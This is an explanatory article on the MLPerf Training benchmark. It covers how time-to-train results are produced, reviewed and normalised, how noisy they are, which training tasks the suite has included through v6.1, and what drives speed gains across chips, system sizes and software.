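# MLPerf Training: what time-to-train benchmarks show about AI hardware and compute trends

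## What time to train measures and how a result is produced

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a computer system takes to train a machine-learning model to a set quality. Training fits the model to data by adjusting its parameters, a large collection of numbers that are often random at the start. For each small group of examples (a batch), the system computes how far the model's output is from the desired output and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A full pass through the data is an epoch, and a run may take less than one epoch or several dozen. At intervals, the system tests the model on examples kept out of training, since the aim is a model that does well on new data.

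Large training runs occupy thousands of accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for the arithmetic of training, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. Modest differences in speed are therefore worth a lot of money. Without a common test, a manufacturer could advertise whichever model, settings and measure suited its product. A speed figure can also mislead if it ignores the quality of the finished model. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) observed that some speed-ups perform the same operations faster, while others, such as lower-precision arithmetic, change the training procedure and can leave the model less accurate on new data.

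### From DAWNBench to MLCommons

DAWNBench, a competition that Coleman's group at Stanford ran from November 2017 to April 2018, was an early attempt to measure speed and quality together. Its main task was to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, until the correct label was among the model's five best guesses 93% of the time. Google, Intel, the research group fast.ai and others did this in under 30 minutes, and later entries took less than three minutes.

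In 2018 Google, Baidu, Harvard, Stanford and other organisations set up MLPerf, which kept the DAWNBench metric but fixed the model for each task and covered seven tasks instead of concentrating on one. The first round of submissions, numbered v0.5, closed in December 2018. At the Hot Chips conference in 2019 the organisers announced MLCommons, a non-profit to house the benchmark, according to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*. MLCommons now has more than 125 members and affiliates. A working group from across the industry writes the rules and the reference code, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, and the goal is to hold two rounds a year. Many of the companies that help shape the benchmark also submit results to it.

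### Time to train, throughput and peak speed

Time to train is the wall-clock time a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset until the model reaches a required score, called the quality target. It differs from throughput, the amount of training data a system processes per second, because a system with higher throughput can still take longer to reach the target.

Higher throughput doesn't always shorten training, usually because of batch size. Larger batches keep the chips busier, but the model gets fewer updates per epoch (one pass over the data) and may need more epochs. Suppose a run takes 60 minutes, and engineers then enlarge the batch. If throughput rises by a factor of 1.3 but the model needs 1.5 times as many epochs, the new run takes 60 × 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 69 minutes.

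Real entries show the same effect. Coleman and colleagues compared two v0.5 entries that trained Transformer, a translation model, on one Nvidia server and on 24. Throughput was 10.9 times higher on the 24 servers, but the batch was almost fifty times larger and the model needed six epochs instead of two, so training was only 3.6 times faster. The trade-off persists in recent tasks, such as one that continues the pretraining (the first, general stage of training) of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. Reference runs listed in MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who write the benchmark's reference code, needed 313,344 text sequences at a batch of 1,152 and 488,448 at a batch of 4,608. A submitter who quadruples the batch must therefore raise throughput by about 56% to finish in the same time. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction*, a server maker's account of the 2023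 round, says MLPerf does not rank systems by throughput because anyone can inflate it by increasing the batch.

Peak chip speed, the maximum arithmetic rate on a data sheet, is even less useful to a buyer. Nvidia's V100, the leading GPU in the first round, had a peak of 15.7 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Coleman and colleagues measured 7.6 trillion while it trained a standard image classifier, largely because the chip spent much of its time moving data to and from memory. In large systems, chips also wait for one another.

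### One submission, step by step

A task begins with its reference implementation, the published code that defines the model and training procedure. The people who write it also propose the quality target. Under MLCommons' guide, they plot accuracy against the amount of training and choose a point just past the bend in the curve. At earlier points, the score is still changing too fast to be stable. At much later points, the curve is so flat that a trivial difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in training time. The target should be close to the state of the art, but they may lower it to keep the run affordable.

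To take part, a company downloads the reference code, reads the rules, joins the submitters' working group and then rewrites the benchmark for its own machine (Mattson 2020). In the closed division, submitters must train a model equivalent to the reference and keep the same data preparation, training method and quality target. The underlying software can be entirely different, and the numerical precision can also change. The reference code uses 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, but Dell's list of approved formats for the 2023 round included formats as small as 4-bit integers.

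Submitters then tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, but only those on a permitted list. For the task that uses Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller version of Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons allows three: the batch size, the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the length of the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. MLCommons (2026) allows the same three for GPT-OSS 20B, a language-model task new in v6.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons prohibits hyperparameter searches because each run costs so much. Most of that task's settings are fixed, and formulas set the rest based on the batch size.

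The clock starts when the system first touches the training or evaluation data. Starting the machines and building the model beforehand are not timed, up to a limit. The clock stops at the first evaluation where the model meets the target, which may be somewhat after the model reached it. For GPT-3, a task that has since left the suite, the working group chose an evaluation every 24,576 training samples. Evaluation took up about 8% of the total time, and a run that narrowly missed the target had to train about 4% longer before the next evaluation. Fewer evaluations would have saved time but added more training after a near miss. Evaluating the image generator Stable Diffusion was so slow that the group moved it outside the timed period. Submitters saved copies of the model during training and scored them afterwards.

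Two runs of identical code can need different numbers of epochs because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Submitters therefore repeat the run a set number of times, discard the fastest and slowest, and average the rest, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. Llama 3.1 405B requires three runs, so its reported time is the middle one.

MLCommons then adjusts the times of runs that converge unusually fast. It publishes reference convergence points, which record how much data the reference implementation needs to reach the target at various batch sizes. If a submission reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference would with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons scales its time up to match the expected number. For example, a hypothetical 48-minute result that used only 96% of the expected epochs would become 50 minutes. This correction removes the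 benefit of lucky random seeds. It also detects code that departs from the reference method, and Dell describes it as a check that a valid entry does not use fewer epochs than a set minimum.

The submitter hands in the logs of every run, the code, the scripts and a description of the machine. Under the 2024 version of MLPerf's submission rules, competing submitters then review one another's work for three weeks, and each must examine at least one other entry. An objection must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. A committee of submitters' representatives, working-group chairs and MLCommons officers tries to reach "grudging consensus" (the rules' term). If it can't, the submitters vote, with one vote per organisation. Companies may vote on their own entries, on the reasoning that their rivals can vote too. The committee can demand a fix, move an entry out of the closed division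 or ask for its withdrawal, and it can waive faults that change performance by less than 2%. In the third week, submitters may also adopt hyperparameters from one another's entries, if the task allows it and they declare it in time, so that a bigger tuning budget gives less of an advantage. MLCommons then publishes all results and code on the same day.

Rival submitters have good reason to look for faults in each other's entries, and they have the code, but they have less reason to object to a practice that suits them all. The committee's deliberations are also confidential. Some outside evidence supports the published times, at least for the first round. Coleman and colleagues reran most of the available v0.5 entries on rented cloud machines and got times in line with the official ones.

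### How much noise remains

MLCommons estimates that averaged results are still uncertain by "very roughly" ±2.5% for imaging tasks and ±5% for all others. The suite has changed a great deal since the early rounds, so these figures need checking.

Coleman and colleagues studied how much results varied between runs in DAWNBench and MLPerf v0.5. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, was below 7% for most official MLPerf entries and 13.8% for the single-server Transformer entry. Their main finding, a variation below 14%, leaves out the multi-server Transformer entries, which varied more. On 24 servers, the model needed 7.2 epochs on average with a standard deviation of 2.1, a coefficient of variation of about 29%. The time per epoch hardly changed, so nearly all the variation came from the number of epochs the model needed.

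This makes the reference convergence points a reasonable guide to the noise in later rounds. The table below uses the v5.1 data (2025) from MLCommons' guide. Averaging divides the spread by the square root of the number of runs, or by somewhat less when the result is the middle of three runs. The margins are twice this reduced spread, which covers about 95% of cases.

| Task | Runs required | Spread of single runs | Approximate margin on the result |
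|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (pretraining) | 3 | 3–4% | ±4–5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (pretraining) | 10 | 3–7% | ±2–5% |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 10 | 8–10% | ±5–7% |
| Flux.1 (image generation) | 10 | 3–6% | ±2–4% |
| RetinaNet (object detection) | 5 | 0–9% | ±0–8% |
| R-GAT (graph data) | 10 | 4–5% | ±3% |
| DLRM-dcnv2 (recommendation) | 10 | 3–8% | ±2–5% |

The 5% figure is fairly accurate, though Llama 2 70B fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model for a narrower purpose) falls a little outside it. The 2.5% figure for imaging seems too low, since both image tasks exceed it at some batch sizes, RetinaNet by a wide margin. Because both results in a comparison are noisy, two results that are each accurate to within 5% need to differ by about 7% before the gap is much evidence of a difference between the machines.

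The number of required runs has always been a compromise between noise and cost. Dell reports that in 2023 submitters had to run a medical imaging task with a very small dataset 40 times, but GPT-3 only three times. The working group can also reduce noise by changing the benchmark itself. Early versions of GPT-OSS 20B had a spread of about 15%, which MLCommons cut to under 5% by no longer reshuffling the evaluation data between tests, changing a constant in the algorithm that updates the parameters, and fixing the range of the random starting values. That task still requires ten runs.

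### Divisions, categories and the missing overall score

Everything so far applies to the closed division, which is for like-for-like comparison of hardware and software. In the open division, submitters may change the model or the training method. An open result can show that a better method exists, but its time is not comparable with a closed one because the two systems may have done different work.

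Each result also has a separate label for whether outsiders can buy or rent the machine. Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, an Available system must have a price, public evidence that it is on offer, at least one outside customer who has already received or rented it, and reasonable supply for others. The submitter of a Preview system promises to make it available by the next round, or by the first round after 140 days if that is later. The submitter must then enter it again and do at least as well, allowing for noise, or the Preview result becomes invalid. All other systems, including experimental hardware and machines a company keeps for its own use, are labeled Research, Development or Internal. The label matters most when a new chip generation appears, because early results may come from hardware that nobody can buy yet.

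MLPerf gives no overall score. An average would need weights, and weights that suit a language-model laboratory would be of little use to a company that trains recommendation systems. It would also need complete sets of results, which hardly anyone submits. Most of the hardware in v0.5 had no result on at least one task. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's own blog, reports that only Nvidia's platform had results on every benchmark in v6.1, published on 16 November 2026. Systems also differ greatly in size, so even on a single task, a system may have the shortest time only because it is the largest. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* therefore require anyone who compares results to state differences in round, division, category and chip count.

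### Whether tuning for speed produces worse models

A system tuned to reach a target quickly might do so without producing a good model. Engineers try many settings against the same evaluation data, and they could end up with settings that suit those examples and little else. The model would then reach the target but do worse on new data than an ordinarily trained one.

Coleman and colleagues tested whether models optimised for fast training still perform well on new data. They collected 2,864 photographs from Flickr that could not have been in ImageNet, had a person check the labels, and ran the optimised image classifiers on them. A standard ResNet-50, the usual image classifier of the time, had the right label among its top five predictions for 92.2% of the pictures, and the DAWNBench versions of the same model scored between 91.3% and 92.6%. When only the top prediction counted, an MLPerf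 entry scored 77.6%, against 77.4% for the standard model. On translation, the two optimised MLPerf models did as well as the reference versions on sentences from outside the training and evaluation data, although they had trained more than 50 times faster.

The lowest DAWNBench scores, up to 0.9 percentage points below the standard model, came from fast.ai entries, which trained on small images first and larger ones later. The test used fewer than 3,000 pictures, so chance alone could produce that gap. The test therefore rules out a large loss of quality but not a small one. The same technique also made training less reliable. When the researchers repeated the runs five times, two of the four fast.ai configurations missed the accuracy target in one or two of the five runs. MLPerf's closed division does not allow that kind of change to the method, and all the official MLPerf runs in the analysis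 reached their targets.

The researchers had helped introduce the metric they were examining, though most of the code they used was public. A more serious limit is the age of their evidence, which covers image classifiers and translation models from 2018, before MLPerf had any task that pretrains a large language model.

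## Which tasks are timed and how much of a real training run they cover

None of the seven tasks from the first round is still in the suite. In December 2018 the suite had an image classifier, two object detectors, two translation models, a recommendation model and a program that learned to play Go. Version 6.1, from November 2026, also has seven tasks, and five of them involve training language models. The table lists the main tasks, with the quality target from each one's most recent round, but omits several others, such as speech recognition and medical imaging. A dash marks a missing detail.

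| Model and task | Dataset | Quality target | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image classification | ImageNet | 75.9% accuracy | v0.5 (Dec 2018) to v4.1 (Nov 2024) |
| Mask R-CNN, object detection | COCO | 0.377 box and 0.339 mask precision | v0.5 to v3.1 (Nov 2023) |
| Transformer, translation | WMT English–German | BLEU score of 25 | v0.5 to v0.7 (July 2020) |
| NCF, recommendation | MovieLens-20M | 0.635 hit rate | v0.5 only |
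| Mini Go, reinforcement learning | Games against itself | 50% wins against a saved model | v0.5 to v2.1 (Nov 2022) |
| BERT-large, language | Wikipedia | 72% of hidden words correct | v0.7 to v5.0 (June 2025) |
| GPT-3 175B, pretraining | C4 | Log perplexity 2.69 | v3.0 (June 2023) to v4.1 |
| DLRM-dcnv2, recommendation | Criteo 4TB | 0.8032 AUC | v3.0 to v6.0 (June 2026) |
| Llama 2 70B, LoRA fine-tuning | GovReport | Cross-entropy 0.925 | v4.0 (June 2024) onwards |
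| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | C4 | Log perplexity 5.6 | v5.0 to v6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining | C4 | Log perplexity 3.3 | v5.1 (Nov 2025) onwards |
| FLUX.1, image generation | CC12M | Validation loss 0.586 | v5.1 onwards |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B, pretraining | C4 | Log perplexity 3.6 | v6.0 onwards |
| GPT-OSS 20B, pretraining | C4 | Log perplexity 3.34 | v6.0 onwards |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning with GRPO | – | – | v6.1 (Nov 2026) onwards |
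| DLRMv4, recommendation | – | – | v6.1 onwards |

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Log perplexity, also called cross-entropy, measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. At a log perplexity of 3.6, a model's prediction is about as uncertain as a random choice among 37 equally likely tokens (e to the power 3.6). C4 is a cleaned collection of English web text.

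MLPerf dropped Llama 3.1 405B after v6.0. The model is not among the seven v6.1 tasks that Nvidia (2026) lists, so DeepSeek-V3 is now the only pretraining task on a very large model.

### How tasks enter and leave

A panel of experts from the AI community curates the suite, according to MLCommons (2026). Task forces within the working group do the detailed work, and competitors serve on them together. For example, AMD, Nvidia and NIT University led the GPT-OSS 20B task force.

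After a proposal in July 2024, a task force compared possible replacements for GPT-3 and chose Llama 3.1 405B. MLCommons explains that GPT-3's design lacked features that newer models had adopted. The Llama family was also popular, with more than 300 million downloads, and Meta had described the training in enough detail to imitate. Every submitter also had to be able to obtain the model, which excludes the unpublished models of the leading American laboratories. The suite therefore uses openly available models and adds them after a delay. For example, the first MLPerf results on DeepSeek-V3 came eighteen months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024.

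MLPerf often replaces an older model with a newer one for the same kind of task. In v5.1, Llama 3.1 8B replaced BERT, and FLUX.1 replaced Stable Diffusion because image generators had moved to a different architecture and grown about tenfold, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*. Other tasks disappear. The object detector RetinaNet and the graph model R-GAT were still in v5.1, but neither is among the seven tasks for which Nvidia gives v6.0 results, so the current results offer little help to someone buying machines to train object detectors. In MLCommons' announcement of the v5.1 results, which insideHPC reprinted, David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, said that the focus on generative AI comes partly at the expense of other applications.

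### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in ordinary text, and every parameter changes after every batch. Memory is the first hardware problem. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the system stores the parameters, their gradients (the directions in which to shift them) and running averages of those gradients. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs about 6.5 trillion bytes, the entire memory of about 80 Nvidia H100s, the chips on which MLCommons tested the reference code. Engineers therefore divide the model among many chips, which must exchange intermediate results throughout each step.

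Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks (the experts), so only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. It needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic per token that Llama 3.1 405B does, but it needs more memory and shifts much of the load to the network. MLCommons describes a reference set-up that spreads each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers and sends each token to at most four of those servers. The results must return before the next layer can start. This traffic arrives in bursts, and Nvidia notes that when many tokens need the same expert at once, they can overwhelm the links to it.

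Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, which is also a mixture of experts, are for submitters with less hardware, and both run on a single server. GPT-OSS 20B took about six and a half hours to reach its target in the tests MLCommons used to set that target.

The fine-tuning task trains Llama 2 70B on long US government reports with summaries. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. Each adapted weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where only *B* and *A* are trained. If *W* is a square matrix with 8,192 rows, it has about 67 million entries. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they have about 262,000 entries together, or 0.4% as many. Training needs gradients and running averages only for *A* and *B*, so it uses much less memory, and chips working on different batches exchange little data. The amount of arithmetic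 falls much less, because every token still passes through all 70 billion original parameters.

Reinforcement learning returned to the suite in v6.1, four years after Mini Go was removed. The new task trains Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model first writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. An update makes the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

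The system therefore has to generate text as well as learn from it, and the two jobs suit different hardware. In training, chips process whole sequences at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In generation, they produce one token at a time and must read the active weights from memory for each, so memory speed often limits generation speed. Chips that finish short answers can sit idle while others finish long ones. After each update, the new weights must also be loaded into the generation software. Nvidia entered the task with two generation programs, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM, so a result here depends on software that the pretraining tasks never use.

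### Full runs and slices

Most early tasks trained a model from random parameters to about the accuracy people expected in use. For example, a ResNet-50 that reached 75.9% on ImageNet was a finished image classifier. Fine-tuning with LoRA is still fairly close to a complete real training run, since a company that adapts a model also starts from someone else's pretrained weights and trains briefly.

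The pretraining tasks time only a slice of a full run to limit cost. Shriya Rishab, co-chair of the working group, said in MLCommons' announcement of v6.0 that GPT-OSS 20B uses a "representative sliver" of training to make results cheaper to produce. By comparison, DeepSeek's technical report puts the full training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That run took nearly two months on 2,048 GPUs. If submitters had to complete it three times, as they must with the Llama 3.1 405B task, a cluster of that size would be busy for almost all of the six months between rounds.

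Many organisations cannot run even part of a real training run. In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) list resource demands and limited access to specialised hardware among the main barriers to AI benchmarking. Drawing on their experience in an MLCommons working group, they also complain that benchmarks too often measure peak performance on the most powerful machines.

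The table compares the three largest pretraining tasks with the runs that produced the original models.

| | GPT-3 175B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Checkpoint after about 12.6 billion tokens | Meta's finished model with a different tokenizer | DeepSeek's published model with a different tokenizer, after 50 steps of adjustment |
| Target (log perplexity) | 2.69 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
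| Tokens in the timed run | About 1.3 billion | 2.6–4.0 billion | Roughly 3–6 billion |
| Tokens in the original run | 300 billion | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Timed share of the original | About 1/240 | 1/6,000 to 1/3,900 | Roughly 1/5,000 to 1/2,400 |

The GPT-3 slice came from about 4% of the way through a normal run. MLCommons' post gives "12.6T" tokens for the checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly or fully trained model), which must be a slip for billion, since OpenAI trained the whole model on 300 billion. The size of the timed part can be worked out from the interval between evaluations, which is 24,576 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is about 50 million tokens, or 4% of a run.

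For Llama 3.1 405B, the task force first tried the same approach and trained a checkpoint on 32 billion tokens. Runs that continued from it varied too much, apparently because the model was still at an unstable early stage. The task force then tried Meta's finished model, but further training on C4 did not improve it. So they replaced its tokenizer, the program that divides text into numbered tokens, with one from another model. Only the first 32,000 of the 128,256 rows in the table that maps token numbers to the model's internal representations carry over, and those rows now stand for different pieces of text, so the already trained model has to learn a new encoding of text.

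The target of 5.6 corresponds to choosing among about 270 equally likely tokens, so a model that has just passed the benchmark predicts text far worse than the one Meta released. The chips do the same arithmetic at each step as in ordinary pretraining, so the time per step is realistic. But the number of steps depends on how quickly a trained model adapts to an unfamiliar vocabulary. A batch size or number format that works well for this adaptation may not be the best choice for training from scratch.

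DeepSeek-V3 also gets a new tokenizer, which disrupted its mixture of experts. The router had learned to distribute the old tokens, and with the new ones it overloaded some experts and left others idle. MLCommons found that this imbalance lasted for about half of the benchmark run, whereas in real pretraining it is a brief early phase. The task force therefore trained the model for 50 steps in advance and distributes the result as the starting checkpoint, which keeps the experts balanced for more than 98% of the timed run. It also set a minimum batch size of 15,360 sequences, the largest DeepSeek used in the original run, to prevent submitters from getting fast times with small batches that no one would use at this scale.

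The two small pretraining tasks start from random weights but stop early. AMD calls the Llama 3.1 8B task "full pretraining", which is right only in that all the weights change. Meta trained the real model on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than a single server could process in a benchmark run.

### What two minutes of DeepSeek-V3 amounts to

The fastest DeepSeek-V3 result in v6.0 came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which reached the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or about 276 chip-hours. The original training run used 2.79 million chip-hours, about 10,000 times as many.

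Part of that gap comes from better equipment. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the older H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. Separating the effect of the equipment from that of training on only a slice of the run requires the number of tokens in the slice, which can only be estimated. In a separate measurement, Nvidia reports 6,338 tokens per second for each Blackwell Ultra GPU on this model. At that rate, CoreWeave's system would have processed 6.3 billion tokens in its two minutes. This is probably too high, since chips in very large systems rarely sustain full speed. The same calculation for a v6.1 entry that took 8.03 minutes on 1,024 of these GPUs gives 3.1 billion. With the minimum batch size, 3 to 6 billion tokens is only about 50 to 100 updates of the model.

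By this estimate, the original run processed about 2,400 to 4,800 times as many tokens as the slice. Newer chips and software account for the remaining factor of two to four. The ratio of 10,000 also depends on the entry chosen. The 1,024-GPU system used 137 chip-hours, which would make the ratio about 20,000.

The slice keeps the part of the work that repeats. The full model has to fit in memory, tokens have to reach their experts on other chips at every step, and the arithmetic has to be accurate enough for the model to keep improving. Accuracy matters more as number formats shrink. Submitters in v6.0 used several different 4-bit formats, and Pavan Yalamanchili, another co-chair, argues in MLCommons' announcement that the quality target reveals the differences between them. The target does catch a format that fails quickly, but a test of 100 updates could still miss small errors that build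 up over trillions of tokens.

MLPerf runs are too short to include many of the delays in a real training run. Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every three hours, so a two-minute run will usually finish without one. After an interruption, engineers must find the fault, reload a checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. MLPerf's timing excludes even the initial start-up of the machines. The benchmark also supplies text that is ready to use, whereas a developer has to collect and filter trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's figure of 2.79 million GPU-hours also understates the effort, because it excludes the company's earlier research and trial runs.

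At the 6,338 tokens per second per GPU that Nvidia reports, 8,192 GPUs would need 3.3 days to process DeepSeek-V3's original 14.8 trillion training tokens, even without failures. For a model like this, that contradicts Nvidia's conclusion from its v6.0 results that companies can compress training cycles of several months into minutes or hours.

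## What makes one result faster than another

Four quantities determine how long a training run takes:

T = C / (N × P × U)

Training time can be written as T = C / (N × P × U), where T is the time to train in seconds, C is the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the quality target, N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak rate in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the run achieves. The equation is true by definition, since U accounts for every delay. Any speed-up therefore requires a lower C or a higher N, P or U.

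Nvidia reports that, with software from June 2026, each Blackwell Ultra GPU in a GB300 system (a rack of 72 such chips) performed 1,648 trillion useful operations per second on DeepSeek-V3. It also reports 6,338 tokens per second per GPU, which works out to about 260 billion operations per token. The chip's peak rate with 8-bit numbers is about 5,000 trillion operations per second, so U was roughly a third. If 1,024 of these chips kept up that rate for 8.03 minutes, the time of one v6.1 entry, C would be about 8 × 10²⁰ operations.

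A newer chip usually has a higher P, and more memory or faster links can raise U as well. Better software mostly raises U. Lower numerical precision raises P, because a chip can multiply numbers faster when they have fewer bits, but it also raises C if rounding errors slow the learning. Rule changes mostly affect C. A stricter quality target increases it, and allowing a better training method reduces it.

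Adding chips raises N but tends to lower U, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. It can also raise C, because a larger system usually needs a larger batch. Each update follows the average gradient over the batch, and a bigger batch makes that average more accurate. Beyond a certain size the extra accuracy helps little, so doubling the batch cuts the number of updates by less than half. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that in v0.5, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs with a batch of roughly 4,000 images but more than 80 with a batch of 16,000, which increased the computation by 30%. At the same utilisation, four times as many chips would then finish only about 3.1 times as fast.

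C can also change a lot on a fixed machine. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of submitters' statements, the server maker HPE describes three runs of Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack. The first took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up to 150 steps cut the time to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size cut it to 50. The chips were the same, so nearly all of this 9.5-fold gain must have come from the change in C. These open-division times are not comparable with closed-division ones, but they suggest that settings designed for thousands of chips can be very wasteful on a rack of 72.

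### The first two rounds

The earliest comparison between rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, is unusually clean because the hardware did not change in the six months between them. Mattson and colleagues compared the fastest 16-chip entries on the five tasks common to both rounds and found that speed had improved by a factor of 1.3 on average. With N and P fixed, the gain had to come from C and U, and it came even though three of the tasks had higher quality targets. ResNet-50, for instance, had to reach 75.9% accuracy instead of 74.9%.

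The fastest entries, regardless of system size, also used far more chips than earlier ones. Mattson and colleagues report a 5.5-fold increase, which they call an average in the text but a maximum in a figure caption. Either way, much of the fall in record times came from larger systems.

"MLPerf Training Benchmark" names three causes for the improvements in results: better implementations of the benchmarks, changes to the rules, and better underlying software. One rule change allowed submitters to use LARS, an algorithm that sets a separate learning rate for each layer of the model, based on the size of the layer's weights relative to their gradients. LARS keeps training stable with very large batches, so allowing it made it practical to use more chips. The paper's authors believed that submitters had built much of the improvement into software that ordinary users would also receive, but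 they did not measure how much. Many of them worked for companies that submitted results.

### DeepSeek-V3 at different scales

The DeepSeek-V3 task, which times a short slice of pretraining, has results on 256 to 10,240 chips. The table combines CoreWeave's account of its v6.0 entries with Nvidia's account of v6.1. The GB200 time comes from What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, a page for investors that draws on the published results table. GB300 succeeded GB200 and is followed by Vera Rubin.

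| Round | System | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v6.0 | GB300 (CoreWeave) | 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 |
| v6.0 | GB300 (CoreWeave) | 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 |
| v6.0 | GB300 (CoreWeave) | 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 |
| v6.0 | GB200 (Nvidia) | 8,192 | 3.34 | 27,400 |
| v6.1 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| v6.1 | GB300 (Nvidia) | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| v6.1 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |

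At 1,024 chips, Vera Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as GB300, which Nvidia rounds to two. The older GB300 still had the shortest time in the round because Nvidia used ten times as many of them, so ranking the two generations by their best times would put the slower chip first. Compared with the 1,024-chip GB300 system, the larger one trained 5.8 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 58%, and used 1.7 times as many chip-minutes.

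Most of the loss at 10,240 chips probably came from U. MLCommons intended submitters to keep the batch between the minimum of 15,360 sequences and about 18,000, so C could not grow much. At the minimum batch, a 1,024-chip system has 15 sequences per chip for each update, but a 10,240-chip system has only 1.5. Each chip does a tenth of the useful work per update, but the delays in sending data between racks don't shrink by the same factor. The 58% figure also depends on the assumption that engineers had tuned both systems equally well.

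Scaling efficiency depends heavily on the range over which a company measures it. CoreWeave calls its v6.0 results "near-linear", meaning that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. Efficiency was 90% when CoreWeave doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 chips, 76% when it doubled again, and 69% over the full fourfold increase. Vera Rubin was about 97% efficient over a fourfold increase from 256 to 1,024 chips, according to Koparkar. But its largest system had half as many chips as CoreWeave's smallest, so the percentages do not show that Vera Rubin scales better. Smaller models can lose efficiency on much smaller systems. Cisco, which sells network equipment and servers, reports 76–80% efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs on its language-model pretraining tasks, where the largest model has 20 billion parameters.

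Communication between machines has limited large systems since time-to-train benchmarks began. Coleman and colleagues found that multi-machine DAWNBench entries could spend more than half their time on communication, mainly to combine gradients after each batch. Mixture-of-experts models add traffic between experts, and Nvidia says their throughput depends as much on communication as on computation.

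### From 2.02 minutes to 1.38

The best DeepSeek-V3 time fell from 2.02 minutes in v6.0 to 1.38 in v6.1, a 1.46-fold speedup with the same type of chip. The number of chips rose from 8,192 to 10,240, a factor of 1.25, which leaves a factor of at least 1.17 due to other causes. That factor is probably larger, since perfect scaling is unlikely at this size. If the extra chips had helped only at the rate of CoreWeave's last doubling, they would have made the run about 1.15 times faster, leaving a factor of 1.28. Noise is too small to explain the remaining speedup, since MLCommons gives a coefficient of variation of 1.5% for this task.

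This calculation holds only if v6.1 kept the v6.0 task, including the quality target of 3.6 and the minimum batch. A lower minimum batch, for example, could have reduced C without any improvement in the machines. CoreWeave set the v6.0 time and Nvidia set the v6.1 time, so the remaining gain may also reflect a better network or more skilled tuning, not only newer software.

Software alone can produce a gain of this size within months. Nvidia reports that it raised the useful rate of a GB300 chip on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second in the three months before the v6.0 results, a factor of 1.27. It lists several changes:

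- Engineers recorded a whole training step as a fixed sequence that the GPU can replay without waiting for the server's main processor. They also merged small operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip. Together these changes gave more than 8%.
- Faster code for the router and for the exchange of tokens among experts gave 5%.
- Better overlap of communication with computation gave 8%.
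- A more even division of the model's layers among groups of chips gave 4%, because fewer chips had to wait for the slowest group.

These gains multiply to about 1.27, which accounts for the whole improvement. But Nvidia also credits a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in the attention layers (the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another), without saying how much it helped. Some of the figures must therefore overlap or have different starting points. They are still a useful guide to what takes up training time, though the same change can matter much more on another task. On GPT-OSS 20B, a far smaller model, replayed steps and merged operations made training 93% faster.

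### Why a new chip helps some tasks more than others

No single number describes how much faster Vera Rubin is than GB300. Nvidia gives these gains per GPU in v6.1, with both systems at the same chip count on each task:

| Task | Chips | Vera Rubin's gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2× |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× |
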